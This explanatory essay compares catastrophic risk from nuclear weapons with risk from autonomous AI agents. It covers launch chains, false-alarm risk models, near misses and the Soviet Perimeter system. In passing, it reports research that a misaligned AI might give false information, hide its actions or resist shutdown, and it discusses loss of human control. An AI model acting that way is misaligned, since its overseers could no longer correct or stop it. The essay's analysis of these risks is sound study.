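# Nuclear weapons and autonomous AI agents as sources of catastrophe

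## Two ways a catastrophe can begin

Since 1945 nuclear weapons have been the standard example of a man-made danger to civilisation. In recent years researchers, company heads and politicians have ranked artificial intelligence (AI) alongside them, and some use what people have learned about nuclear risk as a guide to the risk from AI. But the two kinds of catastrophe can begin differently. A warhead has no aims and, barring an accidental detonation, destroys nothing until people decide to launch it. An AI agent, roughly a program that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, may act on aims nobody gave it. People would have built the program and switched it on, but it could cause a catastrophe without anyone having decided to do harm.

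Both dangers matter mostly because of their worst cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. *Tail risk* is the chance of rare outcomes so much worse than the usual ones that they dominate the expected harm. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a technology kills 10,000 people in an ordinary year and has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing a billion. The expected toll of the rare event is a million deaths a year, a hundred times the ordinary toll. Someone who looked only at ordinary years would miss about 99% of the expected deaths.

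A *deliberately used weapon* does its harm only after people decide to use it. This includes decisions based on false information, such as a leader ordering a launch because a warning system has malfunctioned. An *autonomous agent* is a system that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Companies already sell such systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that their deployment increased sharply during 2025. It distinguishes agents from earlier text and image generators by their ability to act, with direct effects on the systems they connect to.

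A *misaligned goal* is a goal an AI system acts on that its developers did not intend and would reject. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Nobody had told it to prefer that spot, but the training had rewarded going there as much as finding the coin. "Goal" here means what the system's behaviour tends toward, and does not imply that the system wants or feels anything.

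### Three things one could borrow

Using nuclear risk as a model for AI can mean borrowing its probability, its causal structure, or its distribution of harm. A person can accept one of these and reject the others.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the duty of states to regulate AI, comes closest to using the probability of nuclear war to estimate the risk from AI. It argues that people take the prospect of nuclear war seriously even though they assume its probability is not extremely high. Since many AI experts now rate the risk from AI as comparable, the paper concludes that AI development calls for caution. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it adds nothing to the experts' own estimate of the risk. Nuclear war serves only as a comparison, so facts about nuclear weapons would not correct the experts if they were wrong about AI.

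Borrowing the causal structure of nuclear war means identifying the steps that lead to it, including who must act, in what order, and who can stop it, and looking for their counterparts in AI. The counterparts must exist for the comparison to work, even if the two probabilities differ. For instance, a nuclear launch depends on people who can refuse to carry it out. An estimate that gives weight to their refusals applies to AI only if something in the AI case can refuse too.

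The distribution of harm describes how likely small and enormous losses are, and whether anyone can recover from them. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likens AI to nuclear technology on this basis, rather than on physics, because both carry irreversible risks and possibly catastrophic failures. It also notes that the two technologies spread very differently. Fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas an AI model is easy to copy and share once someone releases its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. This difference strongly affects how likely a disaster is and who could cause one, but the worst case could be just as bad with either technology.

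These borrowings are not independent. The probability of nuclear war depends on the steps that lead to it, so if an AI catastrophe would involve different steps, its probability would be the same only by coincidence. Hazards can have similar distributions of harm without similar causes. Pandemics and asteroid strikes, for example, both have terrible worst cases but share no mechanism. However, this similarity is less informative. A planner who knows that a hazard has a heavy tail knows not to judge it by a typical year, but still doesn't know how often the tail event happens.

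Most scholars who write about the analogy use it instead to draw lessons for governing AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such works. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology while AI has uses across the whole economy, that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that private actors do much of the research. Hatz replies that the comparison can be valuable without close similarity. It supplies concepts for describing rivalry between states, makes it possible to discuss ambitious proposals, and helps identify policies that would fail for AI even if they worked for nuclear weapons.

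That is a good defence of using the analogy as a source of policy ideas, but a much weaker defence of using it to estimate risk. People can learn something from a policy that doesn't transfer, but they can't base a risk estimate on a probability that applies to a different risk.

### Who sets the goal, and who can call it off

To compare AI with nuclear weapons, it is more useful to ask what people control than whether the two are alike, because a yes or no can't cover the different kinds of system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It distinguishes the *entity* that sets a goal (a person, a company, a state) from the *system* the entity deploys to reach it. With an ordinary weapon, the distinction is clear, since people are the entity and the weapon is part of their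 system.

A system's place between a warhead in its silo and an agent with its own aims depends on who sets the goal, who chooses the moment, who chooses the means, and who can call it off. The table applies these four questions to a bomb that waits for a president's order, to automated retaliation, and to an autonomous agent with a misaligned goal. An automated retaliation system, such as the Soviet Perimeter, detects an attack and launches a reply, or enables others to launch one, without an order from national leaders at that moment.

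| | Bomb under presidential order | Automated retaliation | Agent with a misaligned goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | National leaders | National leaders, in advance | Nobody; training produced it |
| Who chooses the moment? | The president | The system, once its sensors indicate an attack, or a crew it has enabled | The agent |
| Who chooses the means? | Military planners | Planners and designers, in advance | The agent, step by step |
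| Who can call it off? | The president, until release; anyone in the chain who refuses | Whoever can still switch it off, and any crew left in the chain | Its operators, if they notice in time and still have the means |

Automated retaliation delegates much less to the machine than its reputation suggests. The machine has some control over when to launch, but no control over the purpose. If it fails, it carries out its owners' plan at a time they would not have chosen. With an autonomous AI agent, the error can be in any of the table's rows, including the goal itself.

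The two cases differ most on the last question. A bomb does nothing to prevent its own recall. Bengio and colleagues point out that a misaligned system might supply false information, conceal what it has done or resist shutdown, because each of these would let it continue towards its goal. Chin and colleagues argue that enough disruption can also make people lose control, even if no AI system gains it. If an agent has damaged the networks its operators would use to stop it, nobody can call it off, even if it wasn't trying to avoid shutdown.

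The agent in the table is an extreme case. An agent that books flights for a customer who set the task, watches the screen and can close the program differs from it in two of the four rows. It chooses its means and perhaps its timing, but the customer sets the goal and can stop it. People still play a part in the extreme case. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for AI systems to escape human control in a way that is impossible or extremely costly to reverse: the systems have the capabilities, they tend to use them harmfully, and humans have deployed them where they have or can gain the access to do damage. The third condition involves one human decision or thousands, but none of them is a decision to cause the harm.

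### Joining the two risks and keeping them apart

The best-known attempt to join the two risks is a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. Its signatories called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership signed.

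People have since cited the sentence for more than it contains. It ranks priorities but gives no probability, and it does not specify whether the extinction would come from people misusing AI or from AI systems acting on their own goals. The headline of the press release went further and put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". In the same release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, drew a different comparison, saying that AI researchers needed to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb existed. His point is about timing, and one can accept it while thinking the two dangers have nothing else in common.

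A year later, Klyman and Piliero (2024) compared nuclear weapons and AI in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They grant that both pose catastrophic risks, have peaceful and violent uses, and depend on scarce physical inputs (enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb, advanced chips for a large model), but they think the differences matter more. Firms built 51 notable AI models in 2023, while governments built two. AI has no clear line between civilian and military use comparable to enrichment to bomb grade in nuclear programmes. Once a developer has released a model openly, very little can stop its spread.

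All of this concerns who holds the technology. The article lists ten features peculiar to AI, including that it is general-purpose, decentralised and getting cheaper, but the list omits the possibility that an AI system might pursue a goal its makers did not choose. The closest feature is that AI "can resemble human intelligence". One of the remedies has the same gap. Klyman and Piliero quote Jason Matheny, a former deputy national security adviser, who wants an AI equivalent of the *permissive action link*, a cryptographic lock that restricts access to a nuclear weapon. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union. The lock keeps unauthorised people from using a weapon that cannot act on its own, whereas an AI agent with a misaligned goal could cause harm without anyone gaining unauthorised access.

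The historian Yuval Noah Harari centres his warnings about AI on this difference. He told a London audience in 2023 that atom bombs could not make decisions, and that a human decided to bomb Hiroshima (Taylor, 2023, *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*). In response to Harari, *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) argues that an agent acts with forethought, intention and the capacity to reflect on itself, and that machines currently lack these. Margaryan sees AI as an advanced tool that should stay under human control, and argues that talk of machine agency draws attention away from the people who design and control the machines.

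Much of this disagreement is about the word "agency". Even if Margaryan is right about what agency requires, the coin-collecting program still went to the wrong place, and no person had chosen that place for it. The four questions are about who picks the goal, the moment and the means, and the answer can be "no human being" whatever one thinks about machine minds. Her argument is stronger as a warning about responsibility, because developers who say "the AI decided" may be hoping that nobody will ask who gave it access.

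Other writers give different reasons for locating the danger in human decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government is likely to give a machine the authority to launch, chiefly because political leaders do not give up the most important decision of their lives. It argues that AI still raises the risk of war through arms racing, miscalculation and weapons that leave leaders less time to think. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that AI could help a state find its rival's missiles and submarines, which would make a first strike more tempting and every nuclear power less sure of its deterrent.

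These are serious arguments about nuclear war. Leaders' reluctance to delegate protects against a machine that governments have put in charge of the missiles, although Perimeter suggests that this reluctance has had limits. It doesn't protect against an agent that never received that authority and does its damage by other means. Someone could therefore accept every claim in the AI Frontiers essay and remain just as worried about misaligned goals.

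### AI as a weapon in someone's hands

AI can also be a weapon that people use. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes a 2022 demonstration in which Urbina and colleagues repurposed an AI system built to design medicines. The system generated thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some of them possibly deadlier than any known. If a government or a terrorist group used such a system to make a weapon, people would set the goal, choose the moment and be able to stop. This is similar to the nuclear case, so much of what scholars know about intentions, threats and restraint should apply. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) therefore has some justification for using nuclear arms control as its main guide to military AI, though it concedes that no historical analogy fits perfectly.

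Bengio and colleagues distinguish misuse, where people deliberately use AI systems to cause harm, from malfunction, where the systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways. They class loss of control to a misaligned system as malfunction. Criminals already use AI for fraud and extortion, but in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found only early signs of the capabilities that loss of control would require. By July, Casper and colleagues were calling behaviour that undermines human control a major practical challenge for safety testing.

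Dividing catastrophes into misuse and misaligned goals leaves some cases out. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort society-wide harms from AI by whose actions cause them and whether anyone meant to do harm. Only two of their six types, weaponization by criminals and by states, involve an intention to hurt people. Another is wilful indifference, in which a company doesn't set out to cause harm but foresees it and carries on because the product makes money.

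Some cases also begin as misuse and become a loss of human control. Bengio and colleagues consider a person who instructs an AI system to undermine human control, either out of malice or because they believe machines should be free of it. That person chooses the goal and the timing, as someone using a bomb would. If the attempt succeeds, nobody can stop it, including the person who started it.

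## How nuclear war depends on human decisions

A nuclear launch comes at the end of a *launch chain*, the sequence of warning, assessment, authorisation and execution that connects a sensor to a missile. People work at every step, with very different powers. An officer at a warning centre can report that an alarm looks false. A president can order a launch or decline to, and a missile crew can refuse the order.

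### From the sensor to the silo

In the United States, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) runs the first part of the chain, following a procedure described in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013). Satellites detect the hot gases of a missile launch, and radars detect missiles in flight. When one system indicates a possible attack, operators hold a Missile Display Conference to investigate. If they find a false alarm, the procedure ends. If a second system corroborates the signal, officers convene a Threat Assessment Conference, and NORAD declares high or low confidence that the attack is real. If confidence is high, a Missile Attack Conference brings in the president and the secretary of defense.

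Nearly all alarms end at the first step. In the article's appendix, Barrett and colleagues report between 43 and 255 Missile Display Conferences a year from 1977 to 1983, but never more than two Threat Assessment Conferences a year. They knew of no Missile Attack Conference in U.S. history. The officers at these stages can keep a false alarm from reaching the president, but they can't stop a president who wants to launch, because he can order a launch without an alarm.

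Once officers have briefed the president, he may have up to half an hour to decide if the missiles come from another continent, and effectively no time if a submarine fires them from near the coast. Advisers can voice doubts, but only he has the authority to order a launch. He can do so before the warheads land, or he can *ride out* the apparent attack and rely on the weapons that survive it.

The Soviet chain of command had more points at which a launch could be stopped. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs it from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. In peacetime the Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order until the leaders sent a *preliminary command*, which opened the channels for an order but launched nothing. The leaders would agree on this command in a conference call that probably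 had to include the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Podvig thinks it almost certain that the general secretary could not order a launch alone. The General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before the leaders decided whether to retaliate, and they might have dismissed a single explosion as an accident.

Crews carry out the last step. No crew since 1945 is known to have received a genuine order to attack with nuclear weapons, so nobody knows how many would refuse. The nearest evidence in Podvig's account comes from the mid-1970s, when a malfunction sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to the command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Only one of about thirty centres obeyed, and the rest recognised the order as a mistake. This is encouraging, but an odd alert order in peacetime is much easier to ignore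 than a launch order in a crisis. The officers also didn't believe they were defying their superiors' wishes, since they thought no superior had meant to give the order.

### Two-person rules, locks and delegated authority

A *two-person rule* requires two people to act together before anyone can arm or launch a weapon. If, hypothetically, one officer in a thousand would try to launch without orders, and the two officers' states of mind are unrelated, the chance that both would try is one in a million. The rule also lets either officer block a genuine order. It protects less against a shared mistake than against one person's breakdown, because two people in the same bunker see the same screens.

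During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Air Force did without this safeguard over Alaska. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman (2020) recounts how F-102 fighters took off to escort home an American U-2 spy plane that had strayed into Soviet airspace. The Air Force had replaced the fighters' conventional missiles with nuclear ones because of the crisis. Each fighter had a single seat, so one pilot could effectively decide alone whether to use a nuclear weapon. The Soviet fighters sent to intercept the U-2 never reached it or its escorts.

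A permissive action link locks out unauthorised users, including a weapon's own crew, but it gives no protection once leaders have decided to launch and sent the code. Soviet weapons had no comparable locks in the early 1960s, according to Podvig, and a ship's crew had custody of any nuclear torpedoes it carried.

*Pre-delegation* means giving subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. At the moment of launch, a subordinate judges whether those conditions hold, and the national leader no longer decides. Governments consider it because an enemy who could prevent retaliation by killing the leadership would have a reason to try. The Soviet preliminary command also authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch, provided that its officers had confirmed nuclear explosions and the loss of both the leadership and the General Staff's central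 command post. They would have had to judge this when information was scarcest. An automated system called Perimeter could carry their order to the silos, and how much they would have had left to decide depends on how it worked.

Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Even if they succeeded, the leaders themselves could still order a launch while mistaken about what was happening.

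### Launching on purpose, on a false belief

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler distinguish three routes to nuclear war. In an accidental or unauthorised launch, safeguards fail and a weapon is launched without direction from leaders. In a deliberate first attack, a government strikes on the basis of accurate information. In an inadvertent war, leaders mistakenly conclude that they are under attack and launch what they believe is a counterattack.

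An inadvertent war still counts as deliberate use because the leaders intend to launch the missiles, though they might be horrified by their order if they knew the facts. Most safeguards don't help because the codes are valid, both officers agree, and the crew has no reason to doubt a lawful command. To prevent the launch, someone has to disbelieve the warning.

A crisis makes that harder, partly because of how NORAD assessed warnings. Barrett and colleagues cite the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who found that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence about the enemy's intentions. Positive indications from any two of them justified high confidence in an attack. In a severe crisis the intelligence is already alarming, so one false sensor reading could be enough. NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable its sensors, and in a crisis it would have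 treated an unexplained outage as a sign of attack. A fault that operators would normally dismiss could therefore lead to a warning that reaches the president in a crisis.

One side may believe there is a crisis when the other does not. *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Barrett's report for the research organisation RAND, cites the 1983 NATO exercise Able Archer, which Soviet leaders temporarily mistook for cover for a nuclear strike. NATO did not see itself as in a confrontation.

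### How risk models count the decisions

A *fault tree* is a diagram that breaks an unwanted event into conditions that must occur together (AND) or that can each cause it on their own (OR), so that analysts can combine their probabilities. Barrett draws one for a launch in response to a false alarm. It has two branches joined by an OR, one for a launch during a crisis and one for a launch in a period of calm. In each branch, a serious false alarm must occur, officers must promote it to the highest level, and leaders must respond by launching. In a crisis, a minor alarm can also count as serious if operators fail to resolve it before the leaders run out of time.

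Written as a formula, the yearly rate of such launches is

(1 − c) × a × p × q + c × a′ × p′ × q′

Here c is the fraction of time spent in crisis, a is the number of serious false alarms per year, p is the chance that officers promote one, and q is the chance that leaders answer it with a launch. The marked letters are the values in a crisis.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the launch rate can depend on q. Suppose there are 0.5 serious alarms a year, officers promote 10% of them, and leaders answer 2% of those with a launch. Ignoring the difference between crisis and calm, the rate is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.001 a year, or one launch in a thousand years. Without the last human judgement, every promoted alarm leads to a launch, and the rate is 0.05 a year, or one in twenty years. Over a century at constant rates, the chance of at least one launch rises from about 10% to more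 than 99%.

The fiftyfold difference comes entirely from the made-up 0.02. If leaders launched in half of such cases, removing their judgement would only double the rate. The example also holds the other numbers fixed, but officers might promote fewer alarms if they knew that nobody would check their work.

In 2008, Hellman published an early numerical estimate for a different route to war, in which a crisis like the one over Cuba escalates. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes his calculation. He counted three events in fifty years that could have led to such a crisis, or 0.06 a year. One of the three did, so he put the probability that such an event leads to a crisis at 0.33. He also needed the probability that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the probability that this use grows into full-scale war. He had no historical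 figure for either, so he tried values from 0.1 to 0.5 for both.

Baum and colleagues object that even the first two inputs rest on very few cases, and that a slightly different history could have produced one initiating event or five. Hellman treats the result as a lower bound because it covers only one way for deterrence to fail. He compares the danger to that of living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants.

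The 2013 model by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler uses a similar false-alarm tree to estimate the yearly probability of a launch. They drew each uncertain input at random from a plausible range, calculated the probability, and repeated this 10,000 times. They took alarm rates from the American record for 1977 to 1983. They assumed that a crisis occurs 0 to 0.06 times a year, most likely 0.02, and lasts 13 to 30 days.

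The model assumes that the chance of an alarm remaining unresolved falls exponentially with the time available, and that operators need about 3.5 minutes on average to resolve one. If Russian leaders have 16 minutes, the model's most likely figure for land-based missiles in a crisis, about 1% of minor alarms are still unresolved when they must decide. If a submarine is close enough to leave them no time, practically all are. The median risk in the model would fall by about two thirds if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts.

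The researchers had almost no data on how leaders decide whether to launch. They found one relevant case during a period of calm, a 1995 Russian alarm that did not lead to a launch, and none during a crisis. From that one case, their formula gives an average launch probability of one third for the next such alarm. For a crisis, they treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which averages one half. These figures reflect how little data there was and are not findings about how leaders behave. The researchers concede that their method probably overstates some inputs, though it also omits some pathways, which lowers the estimate. They put more trust in ranges and trends than in any single value.

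They also assume that Russian procedures work roughly like American ones. If Podvig is right that Soviet leaders planned to wait for explosions before ordering a launch, this assumption overstates the Soviet share of the risk. Present-day Russia is harder to judge because its doctrine has explicitly allowed launch on warning since 2020, though Podvig suspects the basic procedures have stayed the same.

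Baum, de Neufville and Barrett give the broadest account, with 14 scenarios for how a nuclear war could start and a list of 60 historical incidents. They divide the scenarios into those where leaders knowingly strike first and those where leaders believe they are retaliating. They deliberately give no overall probability, because it would depend on how close each incident came to war, which specialists disagree about.

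By 2020 Hellman had turned to a simpler argument. If the risk of nuclear war were 10% a year, the chance of getting through sixty years without one would be less than one in 500, so 10% is almost surely too high. He finds 0.1% too low, because it would mean present policies could last about a thousand years before failing. That leaves 1% as the nearest order of magnitude. Evidence supports ruling out 10%, but ruling out 0.1% is closer to intuition, since anyone who trusts deterrence may believe it could last a thousand years.

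| Model | What it covers | Estimated probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war growing out of a Cuba-type crisis | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Barrett and colleagues, 2013 | US or Russian launch on a false alarm | Mean 2%, median 0.9%; 90% range 0.02% to 7% |
| Baum and colleagues, 2018 | All routes to nuclear war | None given |
| Hellman, 2020 | Full-scale nuclear war by any route | About 1% (0.3% to 3%) |

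The estimates overlap, but this is weak confirmation because they cover different events and the 2013 model uses Hellman's crisis rate. The model's range for false alarms alone spans a factor of 350, and its median drops to 0.3% if leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times. Hellman also treats the risk as changing over time. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022), he compared nuclear policy before the war in Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and policy during the war to playing once a year.

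### What people stopped in the near misses

A *near miss* is an event that completes some of the steps towards catastrophe but is stopped at a later one. In most of the famous cases, the person whom popular accounts tend to credit with preventing a war controlled much less than whether a war would start.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to a crew member's account reported by Hellman, the submarine's captain thought a world war might already have begun and ordered the torpedo armed. Baum and colleagues describe two versions of what followed. In one, Vasili Arkhipov, another officer aboard, refused to permit the launch. In the other, he helped calm the captain, who was never close to firing. In either version,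 Arkhipov could stop only one torpedo from one submarine. A nuclear attack on American ships could well have led to war, but that would have depended on decisions in Washington and Moscow.

In 1979 a NORAD technician mistakenly loaded a training tape into an operational computer, which then indicated a large Soviet strike. In 1980 a faulty computer chip produced another false warning of an attack, and bomber crews prepared for take-off. Barrett points out that checking satellite data against radar data does not by itself prevent false alarms like the one in 1980, because the fault is in neither system. The power to stop these alarms lay with the officers assessing them, who could decline to escalate them. If no Missile Attack Conference was held, neither alarm reached the stage of a formal launch decision by the president.

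The Soviet Union had a similar accident in 1978. According to Podvig, the commander of a radar unit in the Far East ran its combat computer in training mode for a visiting party official without telling his superiors. An alarm about a Chinese missile attack reached the General Staff. The command centre of the early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact.

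In the best-known case, Stanislav Petrov was the officer on duty at the Soviet satellite warning centre on the night of 26 September 1983 when the system reported several missiles launched from the United States. His crew found no malfunction, but they could not see the launches in the satellite's images. Petrov reported a false alarm because he thought a surprise attack unlikely, expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, and knew that the new system was unreliable.

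Podvig considers it an exaggeration to say, as many accounts do, that Petrov averted a nuclear war. The alarm had apparently already gone to the General Staff automatically, so Petrov could not have held it back. He had no authority to launch anything and could only send an assessment after the alarm. There is no evidence that his superiors were ready to believe the alarm, and even if they had believed it, the most serious step they could have taken at that point was to issue the preliminary command.

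In January 1995 a Russian radar detected a research rocket from Norway, and the next day President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his "nuclear suitcase", a terminal for communicating with the military leadership. Baum and colleagues write that Russia nearly launched. Podvig doubts that anyone activated the terminals during the incident, because no disinterested source has confirmed it and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the equipment to Yeltsin a day later. Even if the story is true, the command Yeltsin could withhold under the standard procedure was the preliminary one.

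The dispute matters for the 2013 model because 1995 is its only case of leaders deciding about a high-level alarm in a time of calm. Without that case, the average chance of a launch in response, calculated with the same formula, would rise from one third to one half. It would rise even though Podvig's doubts make the incident seem less dangerous, because the incident counts in the model as evidence that leaders are restrained, and it can't be evidence of that if the conference never met.

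### Did human refusal keep the peace?

These stories support a popular claim that humanity survived the Cold War because individuals refused to follow procedure, but the evidence for some of the best examples is weak. Even the officials involved in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis disagreed about the danger. In Hellman's account, Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy put the risk at one in a hundred, and an aide recalled President Kennedy putting the odds of war between one in three and even.

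Even if the heroic accounts of Petrov and Arkhipov are wrong, officers repeatedly recognised false alarms. Podvig attributes this partly to Soviet operators' knowledge that their warning systems often failed, which led them to judge the signals accordingly. A more reliable system would produce fewer false alarms, but its operators might be less inclined to doubt the ones that remained.

Survivorship bias also affects the historical record. By definition, somebody or something stopped every near miss, so a list of near misses will always make the safeguards look good. If a failure had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it. The bias is only partial, because many nuclear wars would leave survivors and historians, but it weakens any inference from the absence of war, including Hellman's argument against a risk of 10% a year. Andrew Bennett, writing on historical case studies, adds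 that classified records leave the known set of close calls biased and incomplete.

Even without this bias, sixty years of peace would be weak evidence about the annual risk of nuclear war. The chance of that outcome is about 55% if the risk is 1% a year and about 94% if it is 0.1%, so it would be unsurprising in either case.

The third difficulty is that people also caused the crises that other people had to defuse. In 1962 American forces rehearsed invading an island whose fictitious dictator was called "Ortsac", Castro spelled backwards. Fidel Castro, convinced that an invasion was coming, urged the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to launch a nuclear strike first. Kennedy and nearly all his advisers initially favoured air strikes followed by an invasion. They did not know that the Soviet forces in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to repel one. In the fault tree, human decisions raised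 the number of alarms and the time spent in crisis, even if they lowered the chance of a launch at the end.

So the record can't show that human involvement made nuclear war less likely overall. It better supports a narrower conclusion, that once people have built the weapons and started a crisis, it helps to have someone who can still decide against the next step. On 23 October 1962, Kennedy and his advisers agreed that if a Soviet missile shot down an American plane over Cuba, they would attack the site that fired it. Four days later, a missile shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot. Kennedy changed his mind and called off the attack, which infuriated his military.

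## Automated retaliation: the Soviet Perimeter system

Kennedy could call off the attack on the missile site because he was alive and in touch with his forces. From the 1970s, Soviet planners worried about a *decapitation strike*, in which the first American warheads would kill everyone who could order retaliation. If it worked, hundreds of Soviet missiles might survive in their silos with nobody to launch them.

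A 2009 interview about the system's history on the website Daily Kos dates the fear to the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to station Pershing II missiles in Europe. In an interview published by the National Security Archive at George Washington University, Vitaly Katayev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on defence, argued that the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow.

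The Soviet Union built Perimeter, which many Western writers call the Dead Hand. General Andrian Danilevich, who wrote much of the General Staff's nuclear strategy, described its origin in interviews published by the National Security Archive. He said engineers first worked on preventing unauthorized launches, then faced the opposite problem of guaranteeing that the missiles would be launched. These aims conflict because a lock that prevents unauthorized launches also prevents a loyal officer from launching if his superiors are dead.

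### The reported sequence

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who helped develop Perimeter, described to the magazine *Wired* in 2009 how it works:

1. In a crisis, a high official switches the system on. Until then it is dormant.
2. The system monitors seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If it detects one, it checks whether any communication links to the General Staff's war room still work.
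4. If they do, and no further sign of attack appears for a period of probably 15 minutes to an hour, the system shuts down. The designers assumed that in this case someone who could order a counterattack was still alive.
5. If the links are dead, the system transfers launch authority to the crew of a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

The crew can then fire *command rockets*, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. These fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. David Hoffman, an American journalist who wrote a history of the system, reports that three duty officers staff the bunker.

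In an ordinary launch chain, missiles stay in their silos if no order arrives, so a broken communications cable prevents a launch. Once someone has switched on Perimeter, that same break becomes one of the conditions for a launch. Engineers call such a design *fail-deadly*.

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two long-range Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) identified the launches as an exercise of the retaliation system, though they had looked like an ordinary test. He had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials had confirmed key details.

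By his account, the General Staff began the exercise from a simulated war room in Leningrad by sending a message to a special radio station in the Moscow military district. The message contained part of the missiles' unlock codes and enabled the station to order a launch by itself. The station sent the order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18, one of the largest Soviet intercontinental missiles, which launched from its silo toward a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

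The exercise is good evidence that the relay worked but weaker evidence about the sensors, because the General Staff started the sequence itself and there was no nuclear explosion to detect.

### Did a machine or a crew decide?

*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995), a study for the Pentagon, contains interviews with former Soviet officials, who contradict each other about Perimeter. They include General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces, and Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a missile research institute who said he had designed the sensor trigger. The table compares Korobushin's and Surikov's testimony with that of Danilevich, Katayev and Yarynich and with the conclusions of three outside researchers.

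| Witness or researcher | Did the Soviet Union build it? | What fires the command rockets? |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, 1992 | Yes, but it is off except in a crisis | Sensors; nobody needs to push a button |
| Danilevich, 1992 | The command rockets, yes; the General Staff found an automatic trigger too dangerous | Unclear, but no automatic trigger |
| Katayev, 1993 | Yes, by the early 1980s | Sensors, once people have switched the system on |
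| Surikov, 1993 | He designed the trigger, but it "was never realized" | No sensor trigger |
| Blair, 1993 | Yes, and Russia keeps it on alert | A highly automated station with a small team |
| Yarynich, 2009 | Yes | A bunker crew, after the system's checks |
| Hoffman, 2009 | Yes | Three duty officers, who must decide |
| Podvig, 2016 | Yes | People, as a last safeguard |

Nobody in the table denies that the command rockets existed, and those who describe a working system agree that someone had to switch it on first. They disagree about whether people would launch the rockets or sensors would do so automatically, a distinction Burr and Savranskaya (2009) also make in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. They also repeat the study's warning that interviews suffer from the passage of time and selective recall.

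The two most definite statements are hard to reconcile. In December 1992 Korobushin told Hines that an automatic system was in place. Nine months later Surikov said that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected the sensor trigger on Korobushin's advice. Korobushin had a reason to make retaliation sound certain, because he was arguing that an American plan to target the Soviet leadership would have been futile. Surikov was talking about his own design and might not have known about another one.

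Danilevich's account is also hard to interpret. He first said that a missile would be launched after seismic sensors registered a massive attack, and that the Soviet Union had built this type of system because the Americans had one. When Hines pressed him on automation, he said that the idea could cause an accidental nuclear war and that planners had rejected it. The most important words are unclear on the tape, and the transcript contains only a guess at them, "not being realized?".

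Much of this is consistent if the Soviet Union dropped a fully automatic version and deployed one in which a crew receives the sensor data. The dates allow this, since Akhromeyev became chief of the General Staff in September 1984, the exercise took place that November, and the system reportedly entered service in January 1985. Katayev's date of the early 1980s doesn't fit, and neither does Korobushin's claim that nobody needed to push a button.

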